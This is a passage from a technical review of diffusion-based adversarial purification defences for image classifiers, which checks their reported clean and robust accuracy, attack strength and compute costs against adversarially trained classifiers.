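OSCP's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 was 73.89% under PGD and 74.19% under AutoAttack, both within 4 points of its clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues don't say whether the attacks' gradients passed through the purifier, but several of their results suggest that the gradients did not.

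DiffPure's measured accuracy was 73.02% under AutoAttack at the same budget, compared with 28% to 39% under the adaptive attacks described earlier. Accuracy near 73% is typical when an attack targets only the classifier.

The running times also suggest that the attacks did not compute gradients through the purifiers. Lei and colleagues finished an evaluation in 3 hours with OSCP and 48 hours with GDMP. GDMP takes about 9 seconds per image, so purifying 10,000 images twice, once clean and once attacked, would take 50 hours even without gradients. With OSCP, 100 attack iterations through the purifier would take about 30 seconds per image, or 83 hours for the test set.

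Lei and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test using ten iterations of Diff-PGD at 8/255. Diff-PGD is designed to produce perturbations that survive a diffusion model. With a ResNet-50, OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy and DiffPure kept 53.8%. This attack is also weak, because better attacks had pushed DiffPure below 40% with half the budget. OSCP also ran with more noise than usual (t* = 0.25 instead of 0.2), while DiffPure ran with less (0.1 instead of its usual 0.15 for ImageNet), which could explain much of OSCP's advantage.

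The Diff-PGD test didn't average over random runs. Lei and colleagues consider averaging unnecessary because their consistency model is deterministic, and they fixed the random seed in every experiment. But OSCP still adds random noise to the latent code before the model runs. If a deployed system draws fresh noise for each image, an adaptive attacker should average over it. If the system always uses the same noise, the attacker may be able to learn it and would then face a deterministic defence.

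A proper test of OSCP on 512 images would take about 17 hours on one GPU. One gradient through OSCP should take about 0.3 seconds, so an attack with 20 iterations, the number Lee and Kim used on ImageNet, and 20 random runs would take two minutes per image.

OSCP's results on faces are even harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues attacked three face-recognition systems so that each would mistake a person for someone else, and reported that the defence succeeded on 84.9% to 97.8% of 1,000 images. They counted the defence as successful whenever the purified face no longer matched the attacker's target, so a purifier that made every face unrecognisable would score 100%.

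### DBLP

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) uses the same Stable Diffusion model and a similar distillation procedure, but replaces OSCP's edge map with one that combines edges found at several levels of blur. This raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 74.8% with an ordinary edge map to 75.6%, and made the purified images visibly closer to the originals.

| Test of DBLP | Without purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
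|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, PGD at 4/255 | 80.55% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 80.55% | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, PGD at 8/255 | 80.55% | 77.4% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ attack | 96.36% | 94.8% | 58.4% |

The clean-accuracy loss is 2.4 to 3.2 points on ImageNet and 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy can't depend on the attack, so the variation between the ImageNet rows must come from different images or random draws. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the tests used 500 images. DBLP's advantage over OSCP on ImageNet is less than 2 points, which is within the sampling error for a test of that size.

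Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, again as would be expected if the ImageNet attacks were designed without taking the purifier into account. Huang and colleagues nevertheless compare their results with much lower DiffPure results from adaptive attacks, such as 44.39% under AutoAttack. Under Diff-PGD at 8/255, DBLP's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 63.0%, 4 points above OSCP's. With a ViT-B/16 it was only 38.2%, compared with 34.1% for OSCP and 16.6% for DiffPure. Huang and colleagues present this as a test of transfer between classifiers, not as an attack tailored to DBLP.

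The CIFAR-10 result looks more like what a strong attack would produce. If the attack used gradients through the whole purifier, the result would be a substantial improvement over DiffPure's robust accuracy in the low to mid 40s, but Huang and colleagues don't say that it used them.

DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image. Huang and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for OSCP and 53 seconds for DiffPure. Both times are several times longer than those Lei and colleagues measured, so Huang and colleagues probably used a slower GPU. It isn't clear why DBLP is four times faster than OSCP on the same hardware, since both run the same autoencoder and a diffusion network of the same size. Differences in image size or numerical precision could explain it.

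### Training cost and independence from the attack

OSCP's training takes 20,000 iterations on batches of four images. It uses LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights and so needs far less memory than retraining the whole network. Most of the computation goes into creating adversarial examples, because each of the ten PGD iterations requires a forward and backward pass through the decoder and a ResNet-50.

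At 512 × 512 pixels, training takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds, about as many as DiffPure needs to purify 20,000 photographs. At the speed assumed earlier for large batches, that is four or five hours on an H100. DBLP uses 100 PGD iterations instead of ten, so its training would take nearly ten times as much computation at the same image size. A busy service would soon save more computation on purification than either training run uses. These estimates exclude the original training of Stable Diffusion, which a defender can download.

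Training on adversarial examples weakens the claim that purification works without knowledge of the attack or classifier. OSCP and DBLP are both trained on PGD perturbations made against a ResNet-50, and Lei and colleagues describe OSCP as a hybrid of purification and adversarial training. Tests against the same kind of attack and classifier could therefore favour these purifiers over DiffPure, which was trained on neither.

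OSCP doesn't seem to depend heavily on that training, though. The public consistency model came within 3 points of the full system's robust accuracy, even though its training included no adversarial examples. OSCP also performed about as well as DiffPure against four kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on, including artificial fog and snow.

DBLP may depend on it even less. Its training examples contain the clean code, random noise and an adversarial perturbation multiplied by

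α(T) · (1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(T))]

where T is the end of the forward process. Huang and colleagues chose this factor so that the purifier wouldn't need to know the perturbation when it is in use. In Stable Diffusion's full schedule, α(T) is about 0.005, which makes the factor 0.001 at t = 0.2. The student would then see only a thousandth of the perturbation during training, and the procedure would be almost identical to ordinary consistency distillation. The factor is much larger if T means the purifier's own noise level, but the published training algorithm seems to cover the whole schedule.

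Huang and colleagues report 73.5% robust accuracy with the ordinary consistency loss and 75.6% with their own. If the factor really is that small, the 2-point gain probably comes from sampling error or from the additional loss that pulls the output towards the clean image's latent code.

### LightPure

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier designed for drones, cars and other devices with little computing power. The purifier works directly on pixels, adds all of its noise at once and removes it with a single pass through a generator.

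Khalili and colleagues train the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from real images. This pushes the generator to produce one plausible image instead of a blurred average. Another loss rewards structural similarity.

Khalili and colleagues report that LightPure runs up to ten times faster than diffusion purifiers and twice as fast as older GAN-based ones on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. They also report slightly better accuracy and robustness. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, including against attackers who know the gradients of the whole system. They consider an attacker who knows only the classifier more realistic for mobile devices. Because the purifier runs in one pass, other researchers could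 check the robustness claim with little computation.

### Searching for the clean image

CMAP, a purifier by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, uses a consistency model without adding noise to the input. It starts from ten random noise vectors, turns each into an image with one model evaluation, and adjusts the vectors until the images resemble the input. The classifier then labels all ten images, and a vote decides the final label. The noise vectors are as large as the image, so CMAP gains nothing from compression.

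A penalty keeps the vectors close to the random noise the model was trained on. Without it, a long search would reproduce the adversarial perturbation as well. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.53% to 88.73% and raised robust accuracy from 65.07% to 74.60%. Weights above 0.0005 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

CMAP's search is slow even though generating each image takes only one evaluation. On CIFAR-10, it adjusts each of ten vectors 200 times, and each adjustment needs a forward and a backward pass. This is equivalent to about 6,000 forward evaluations, 60 times DiffPure's 100. CMAP needs no adversarial examples for training, and on CIFAR-10 it uses a public consistency model without further training.

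At 8/255, CMAP's 74.60% under PGD+EOT would be far above any other purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the attack took its gradients from a diffusion process that stood in for CMAP, not from the search CMAP performs. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 80.73%, slightly higher than the 78.67% at 8/255. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, so AutoAttack must have missed perturbations that work.

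They also designed an attack for CMAP that searches for adversarial examples among the images the consistency model can generate. It lowered accuracy to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on ImageNet-100, where ordinary PGD+EOT had lowered it further, to 39.87%. Their attack optimises the classifier's error on the attacked image before purification, so it doesn't follow gradients through CMAP's search either.

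On ImageNet-100, the search lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 78.62% to 61.93%. Replacing the consistency model with a pretrained autoencoder raised clean accuracy to 68.20% and robust accuracy from 39.87% to 43.60%, although the attack on that version used only the classifier's gradients. The autoencoder version still lost 10 points of clean accuracy without adding noise to the input, far more than OSCP lost at its lowest noise level. DiffPure lost 20 points in the same test, so small images may partly explain the large losses.

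## Can the accuracy loss be reduced?

On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level separately for each image cuts DiffPure's clean-accuracy loss from about 5 points to 1.5, with no measurable drop in robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the same method recovers only about 2 points. Other methods place the noise unevenly, keep parts of the input, retrain the purifier or the classifier, or skip purification for images that look clean. Most of these methods give an attacker something new to exploit. For example, if clean-looking images skip purification, an attacker can try to craft adversarial images that look clean, and a purifier that keeps more of the input may also keep more of the perturbation.

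### More noise where the classifier looks

The purifier from Pei and colleagues' *Divide and Conquer*, which loses only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, runs the classifier once on the incoming image before adding any noise. It combines each block's final activations across channels and enlarges the resulting maps to the size of the image. The pixels where any map exceeds a threshold form a mask. The purifier adds heavy noise to the masked pixels and light noise to the rest, on the theory that a perturbation does most of its damage where the classifier responds most strongly. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest with noise levels of 0.2 for the masked pixels and 0.05 for the rest, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.17 on the usual schedule.

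A diffusion network requires the same amount of noise in every pixel, so the reverse process has two stages. From the high noise level down to the low one, the network denoises only the masked pixels, and at each step the purifier refills the other pixels from the input, with fresh noise at the current level. The printed formula swaps the two regions, presumably by mistake. Once both regions are at the low noise level, the network denoises the whole image as usual.

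The first stage fills in the masked region, and the new content can clash with its surroundings. An existing remedy repeats each step about 20 times. Pei and colleagues replace the repetitions with one jump back to a noisier image and a single DDIM step back to the lower noise level, which cut the time for a ten-step CIFAR-10 run from 64 seconds to 7. The defence still needs two network evaluations per step instead of one, plus the extra classifier pass.

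| Dataset and purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD+EOT) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DiffPure at 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure at 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |
| ImageNet, mask with 0.4 and 0.2 | 74.51% | 60.06% |
| SVHN, DiffPure at 0.2 | 92.57% | 35.54% |
| SVHN, eight-round scheme | 95.55% | 49.65% |
| SVHN, mask | 90.04% | 62.50% |

On ImageNet the mask avoids the 12-point drop that comes from using the higher noise level everywhere. Accuracy is even slightly higher than with uniform noise at 0.2, although every pixel gets at least that much noise. The difference is small enough that sampling error could explain it. It could also come from the fresh noise on the unmasked pixels, which gives the network several different noisy versions of them, or from averaging the classifier's outputs over several purifications, as the published algorithm does. On SVHN clean accuracy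 is 5.5 points lower with the mask than with the eight-round scheme, perhaps because the classifier's attention covers most of a digit.

The threshold works much like t*. In Pei and colleagues' tests, shrinking the mask steadily raised clean accuracy, while robust accuracy peaked at an intermediate mask size and then fell as more of the perturbation remained.

The mask's gain in robust accuracy over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is larger than the published table shows. The table lists DiffPure at 56.84% under PGD+EOT, but Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, and the rest of the row matches their results exactly. With the lower figure, the gain is 12.5 points instead of 2.5.

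All of these robust accuracies come from an attack that may have missed the mask's main weakness. The unprotected classifier computes the mask from the attacked image. An attacker could try to weaken the activations in an important region until it drops out of the mask, or put the perturbation where the noise is light. The mask has a hard threshold, so an attacker can't use ordinary gradients to change it. Pei and colleagues used gradients from a surrogate process and report no attack aimed at the mask.

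### Keeping the low frequencies

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces FreqPure, which uses the Fourier transform to represent an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). Across several classifiers, attacks and perturbation budgets, attacked images differed from the originals more at high frequencies than at low ones, in both amplitude and phase.

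FreqPure therefore keeps low-frequency information from the input. At each reverse step, the network estimates the clean image, and the purifier makes two changes to that estimate:

- It replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the input.
- It moves each low-frequency phase to within a fixed distance of the input's phase.

The sampler then uses the corrected estimate to draw the next, slightly less noisy image. The Fourier transforms take less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of one evaluation of the ImageNet network, so they add almost no computation.

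On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, FreqPure has 92.19% clean accuracy and 59.39% robust accuracy under PGD+EOT at 8/255. DiffPure's clean accuracy in the same table is 90.07%, about 2 points lower, but an ablation shows that most of this difference doesn't come from FreqPure's frequency steps.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 91.79% | 71.68% |
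| Amplitude only | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase only | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Without the frequency steps, the purifier is essentially Lee and Kim's eight-round scheme with different step counts, and it reaches 91.79% accuracy. Adding both steps corrects only two more of the 512 test images, perhaps because the noised image already preserves low frequencies fairly well. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while photographs are strongest at low ones.

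FreqPure doesn't improve clean accuracy on ImageNet either. It scores 71.88%, about 2 points below DiffPure at t* = 0.2, although its robust accuracy at 4/255 is higher (59.77% versus 40.63%). *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps FreqPure's reverse process and adds a forward process that adapts the noise to the image's frequency magnitudes.

Other purifiers show that staying close to the input can greatly reduce robustness, even when it improves clean accuracy. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guided purifier GDMP had 74.22% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 6 points more than DiffPure, but 0.39% robust accuracy, compared with DiffPure's 30.34%. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with full gradients, guidance towards the input raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 42.2% to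 22.1%. NADD's ring proximity correction and the small pixel changes made by MAEP, a non-diffusion purifier, raise the same concern.

Pei and colleagues say that copying the low-frequency phases outright would preserve the perturbation, so FreqPure only limits how far those phases can move. But it does copy the low-frequency amplitudes outright. If an attacker brightens the whole image by 8/255, that change lies entirely in the lowest frequency, and FreqPure restores it at every step.

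That premise about low frequencies comes from attacks in which the attacker had no reason to favour them. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that use gradient descent to change an image's magnitudes or phases directly, and an attacker could confine such changes to the frequencies FreqPure keeps. Kassis and colleagues defeated other purifiers with smooth perturbations that are also mostly low-frequency, though they exceed the 8/255 budget. Pei and colleagues' main tests used PGD+EOT, AutoAttack and BPDA+EOT. They acknowledge that their defence is hard to evaluate because computing gradients accurately and quickly remains difficult.

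### A noise level for each image

Sun and colleagues vary t* from image to image without changing the reverse process. Their method, SSNI, uses the length of the score to estimate how unusual an image is. The score is short for a typical clean image and grows as a perturbation moves the image away from the data the model learned. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, larger perturbations produced longer scores. The score's length also depends on the noise level at which the network computes it, so SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels, up to step 20 of the 1,000-step schedule.

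If s is the length of this average for an image x, the main version of SSNI sets the noise level to

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average of s over 5,000 clean images, τ = 20 controls how sharply the noise level responds to s, and the constant b lets that level exceed t*. If t* is 100 steps and b is zero, a clean image with an average s gets 50 steps of noise, one with s 20 above average gets 73, and one with s 40 above average gets 88. Halving the noise level from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.17.

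Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three existing purifiers. The table shows results under PGD+EOT for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Dataset and purifier | Clean, before | Clean, with SSNI | Robust, before | Robust, with SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% | 48.63% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% | 40.95% |
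| CIFAR-10, eight-round scheme | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% | 56.45% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23% | 70.25% | 30.34% | 33.66% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22% | 75.07% | 0.39% | 5.21% |
| ImageNet, eight-round scheme | 70.18% | 72.69% | 42.45% | 43.48% |

If the CIFAR-10 classifier came from RobustBench, DiffPure's clean-accuracy loss falls from 5.1 points to 1.5. Most of the six changes in robust accuracy are within the sampling error for 512 images, but none is negative, and clean accuracy rises in every row. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

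The added computation is modest on small images but not on large ones. On an A100, DiffPure's time per image rose from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues call the overhead minimal, although it is 61% on ImageNet. The measured times show no saving from clean images given half the noise, which should need only half the reverse steps.

SSNI works only if attacked images have longer scores than clean ones, so the obvious attack is to keep the score short. Sun and colleagues say that their PGD+EOT and BPDA+EOT attacks account for the whole defence, including the rule that sets the noise level. Robust accuracy barely changed under PGD+EOT, which is encouraging. But the number of noise steps is a whole number, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack could miss perturbations that keep the score short. A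 more direct test would penalise long scores while searching for a perturbation. The attacker could also use less of the perturbation budget, since smaller perturbations produce shorter scores.

The rule failed in one of Sun and colleagues' ablations. When they computed the score at a single noise level instead of averaging, clean accuracy still improved noticeably, but robust accuracy fell.

### Retraining the purifier

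DiffPure's network has learned to remove random noise from clean images, and any adversarial perturbation is a surprise to it. ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model that gives Li and colleagues' paper its title, trains the network on noised adversarial images and teaches it to end at the clean originals. For a clean image x, random noise z and a perturbation δ, the network's training input is

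x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z + c(t) · δ

with

c(t) = α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))]

At t = t*, c is √α(t*), so the input is exactly what the purifier receives during an attack. At t = 0, the perturbation is gone. For t* = 0.1, about 26% of it remains at t = 0.05. Li and colleagues derived c(t) by requiring δ to cancel out of the reverse step, because δ is unknown during purification. The network learns to predict z plus a matching share of δ, so the usual formula for the clean image removes both. DBLP, the distilled purifier, uses the same factor.

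To produce δ, Li and colleagues pass the network's one-step estimate of the clean image to a frozen classifier and run three iterations of PGD to increase the classifier's error. They keep t and z fixed during these iterations, so they don't need to average over random draws. Robust accuracy was 47.7% with this method, but about 44% when they drew new values at each iteration or left out the classifier.

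The table compares ADBM with DiffPure. Both used DDIM, with five steps unless otherwise noted in the row, and Li and colleagues attacked both with full gradients.

| Test | Clean, DiffPure | Clean, ADBM | Robust, DiffPure | Robust, ADBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, one step | 92.3% | 91.5% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 93.9% | 93.5% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
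| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 77.3% | 79.5% | 22.2% | 25.2% |

ADBM mainly improves robust accuracy, but a defender can trade some of that gain for clean accuracy by adding less noise. In Li and colleagues' noise sweep, DiffPure needed t* = 0.13 to reach 47.85% robust accuracy, with 89.84% clean accuracy. ADBM reached about the same robust accuracy at t* = 0.1 with 91.9% clean accuracy, roughly 2 points higher.

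Fine-tuning does not slow purification, because it changes only the network's weights. It takes 30,000 steps, which Li and colleagues describe as a tenth of the original training. Each step also includes three attack iterations, and each iteration requires at least as much computation as an ordinary training step, so fine-tuning requires at least two-fifths of the computation used in the original training.

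ADBM was trained only on ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, but on CIFAR-10 it also beat DiffPure against ℓ1 attacks (49.6% to 44.3%) and ℓ2 attacks (63.3% to 60.8%). Li and colleagues also tested a purifier trained with a WideResNet-70-16 on a vision transformer. ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 25.0% for DiffPure. A purifier trained with the transformer itself reached 30.9%, so about a third of the gain over DiffPure depended on training with the target classifier.

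If the training loss reached zero, one DDIM step would provably recover the clean image exactly, but even the best possible network has a positive loss.

Yeh and colleagues train a purifier to aim slightly beyond the clean image, in the direction that lowers the classifier's error. They first tried this with DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 classifier, a target one step beyond the clean image raised clean accuracy from 88.38% to 89.26% and robust accuracy under a BPDA attack from 47.37% to 56.34%. With seven steps, clean accuracy fell back to 88.42% and robust accuracy fell to 52.31%.

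The training targets use the correct labels, but the purifier has to infer the right direction from the image alone. If an attack makes a cat look like a dog to the purifier, overshooting could push the image further towards "dog". BPDA is a weak attack, so this test doesn't show how well the method would resist an attack that uses exact gradients.

### Retraining the classifier

A defender can also leave the purifier unchanged and fine-tune the classifier on purified training images, keeping their original labels. The classifier can learn to cope with blur, odd textures and shifted colours, but it can't recover details that the noise has destroyed.

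Fine-tuning can still produce a large gain when the images are badly blurred. In Carlini and colleagues' one-shot defence, it recovered almost 9 points of clean accuracy at σ = 0.5. DiffPure adds less noise on CIFAR-10, so there is less accuracy to recover.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to reduce robustness, since it raised certified accuracy in the *Consistency Purification* tests. But those certificates don't cover the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and Singh and Subramanyam used only weak attacks to test their fine-tuned classifier at that limit.

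Fine-tuning doesn't increase inference time per image, but it requires purifying the training images. Purifying the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, one at a time, would take about three and a half hours on an RTX 3090 with five DDIM steps, or two and a half days with 100 steps. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 12 days on an H100 with DiffPure in large batches. Repeating the purification with fresh noise in every epoch would multiply these times. The defender also has to repeat the fine-tuning for each new classifier.

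### Purifying only suspicious images

If a detector could recognise attacked images, the system could send everything else straight to the classifier. Let f be the share of clean images that the detector flags by mistake and m the share of attacked images that it misses. Suppose its mistakes are unrelated to how hard an image is to classify. If the purifier's usual clean-accuracy loss is L, then

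clean accuracy = accuracy without purifier − f · L

Suppose a detector sends only the images it flags to the purifier, and that it misses a fraction m of attacked images and flags a fraction f of clean ones. The unprotected classifier gets almost every missed image wrong, so robust accuracy is about (1 − m) times the purifier's robust accuracy. If the detector uses D network evaluations and the purifier uses N, a clean image requires D + f · N evaluations on average.

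On CIFAR-10, DiffPure lowers clean accuracy from 94.78% to 89.02%, reaches 46.84% robust accuracy and uses 100 evaluations per image. If only images flagged by a detector were purified, and the detector used one evaluation, flagged 5% of clean images and missed 10% of attacked ones, clean accuracy would rise to 94.5%, a loss of only 0.3 points. The average clean image would need 6 evaluations instead of 100. Robust accuracy would fall to 42.2%, and flagged images would still have to wait for the whole reverse process.

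The loss would be larger if the detector flagged mainly unusual images, which a diffusion model is more likely to replace with something typical. In the worst case, purification would cause a mistake on every flagged image, and the loss would be 5 points, nearly as much as before.

The greater danger is that m depends on the attacker. A detector that misses 10% of ordinary attacks could miss many more of those designed to fool both it and the classifier. At a miss rate of 50%, robust accuracy would be 23%, and at 100% it would be close to zero. A perturbation that gets past the detector only has to fool an unprotected classifier, which may take much less than the full perturbation budget. If the detector uses the length of the score, a smaller perturbation is also harder to detect. SSNI is less exposed to this attack because it applies about half the usual noise level even to an image with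 an ordinary score.

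## How do purifiers compare with adversarially trained classifiers?

On CIFAR-10, the strongest adversarially trained classifier is more accurate than DiffPure on clean images, is much more robust, and needs about a thirtieth of the computation per image. Adversarial training also leads on ImageNet if the defender can choose the classifier. Purification is still useful when the defender can't retrain the classifier or doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

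### How DiffPure lost its lead

In 2022, DiffPure appeared to outperform adversarially trained classifiers. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, which Gowal and colleagues had published in 2021, scored 87.50% and 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's lead in robust accuracy was 3.0 points with a ResNet-50, 5.1 with a WideResNet-50-2 and 7.7 with the vision transformer DeiT-S.

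Under better attacks, DiffPure's 5-point lead on CIFAR-10 became a deficit of more than 16 points. Lee and Kim measured 46.84% robust accuracy for DiffPure, while the classifier from Gowal and colleagues had 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. The classifier's score hardly changed because it is deterministic and runs in one pass, so the 2022 attacks could already use its exact gradients.

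The reversal was less complete on SVHN and ImageNet. On SVHN, DiffPure had lower robust accuracy than an adversarially trained classifier (34.30% versus 60.90%) but higher clean accuracy (97.85% versus 94.15%). With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DiffPure had almost the same robust accuracy as the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison (38.71% versus 39.11%), and its clean accuracy was 7.6 points higher. However, the ImageNet attack on DiffPure was short, and a stronger one lowered its robust accuracy to 28.13%.

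Purifiers also did well against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If each WideResNet-28-10 system is judged by the lower of its accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack, DiffPure scored 79.45% and Lee and Kim's eight-round scheme 83.59%, compared with 78.80% for the best adversarially trained classifier in their table. Lee and Kim nevertheless ranked adversarial training first because they compared accuracies under PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack on an ordinary deterministic classifier.

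### Adversarial training since 2022

Adversarially trained classifiers have also improved. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks 75 of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

RobustBench's ranking doesn't include DiffPure because it accepts only defences that are deterministic, have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop at inference. Defences without these properties often just make attacks harder to compute. Comparing the two approaches therefore means combining results from different tests. In the table below, the purifiers faced PGD+EOT on 512 images, and the other classifiers faced AutoAttack, usually on the full test set. The figures in the last column are calculated from the networks'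 layer sizes. The figure for the five-step purifier is the sum of 90 billion for the diffusion network and about 39 billion for the classifier, which was probably the larger WideResNet-70-16.

| System, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.07% | 46.84% | 1,800 billion |
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps at t* = 0.13, probably WideResNet-70-16 | 89.84% | 47.85% | about 130 billion |
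| Eight rounds, ten draws, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.16% | 55.82% | 85,000 billion |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% | 5.2 billion |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 5.2 billion |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 11.5 billion |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53 billion |

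The WideResNet-82-8 has higher clean and robust accuracy than any purifier in the table, and a whole prediction takes less arithmetic than one evaluation of DiffPure's diffusion network (18 billion multiply-adds). With a WideResNet-28-10, the best of the newer purifiers, including Nguyen and colleagues' NADD, reach close to 60% accuracy under PGD+EOT, about 8 points below the 2023 classifier with the same architecture.

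Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but the loss on CIFAR-10 has become small. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%, so the 2023 classifier loses 2.3 points, compared with about 5 for DiffPure. Against ℓ2 attacks, there is no visible loss. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean and 83.68% robust accuracy, which matches the eight-round purifier's robustness and exceeds its clean accuracy by 5 points.

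### Diffusion models as a source of training data

Much of this progress came from diffusion models too. Researchers use one to generate millions of extra labelled images before training, instead of running it on every input. Adversarial training needs more varied examples than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

According to RobustBench's notes, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, Gowal and colleagues used an additional 100 million synthetic images in 2021. Their WideResNet-70-16 has 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 85.29% and 57.14% for their 2020 classifier, which had the same architecture but no additional data. Other changes to the training may explain part of the 9-point gain in robust accuracy.

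The 2023 classifiers come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The WideResNet-28-10 from that paper has 4.9 points higher clean accuracy and 3.9 points higher robust accuracy than the 2021 classifier. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) mentions that the CIFAR-10 records of that period relied on 50 million additional images, probably referring to this work.

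Using a diffusion model this way avoids two problems of purification. The classifier classifies the original image, so no added noise hides its details. An attacker has no purifier to exploit, since the diffusion model isn't part of the deployed system.

### Is NADD's ImageNet result a record?

NADD has 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. A copy of the benchmark's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* lists 20 classifiers with higher robust accuracy at the same budget, and 11 of them also have higher clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD's result as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but these classifiers show that it isn't a record for adversarial training.

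| Defence, ImageNet at 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| NADD with ResNet-50 | 76.23% | 44.23% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| MixedNUTS (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

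These results were available well before the NADD paper appeared in January 2026. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the RobustBench repository as 31 March 2025. Nguyen and colleagues compared NADD with only four adversarially trained classifiers, all published between 2019 and 2021. The strongest had a robust accuracy of 39.11%.

NADD beats the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers by a wide margin. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that needs about as much computation as ResNet-50, is 5 points more robust than NADD when adversarially trained, though 3.5 points less accurate on clean images. The larger classifiers' advantage over NADD therefore doesn't come from size alone. The ViT-B matches NADD's clean accuracy almost exactly and is 10 points more robust. Both the ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-B have a few convolutional layers at the input instead of the usual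 patch layer.

AutoAttack is usually weak against randomised purifiers, so this comparison favours NADD. The scores that NADD's paper lists for three rival classifiers partly offset this advantage. They are labelled AutoAttack but match the PGD results that Lee and Kim published, which are 2 to 4 points higher than RobustBench's AutoAttack scores for the same classifiers.

NADD might do better on ImageNet with a larger classifier, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one there. On CIFAR-10, switching from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised its PGD+EOT score by only half a point. On ImageNet, a larger classifier would probably raise clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

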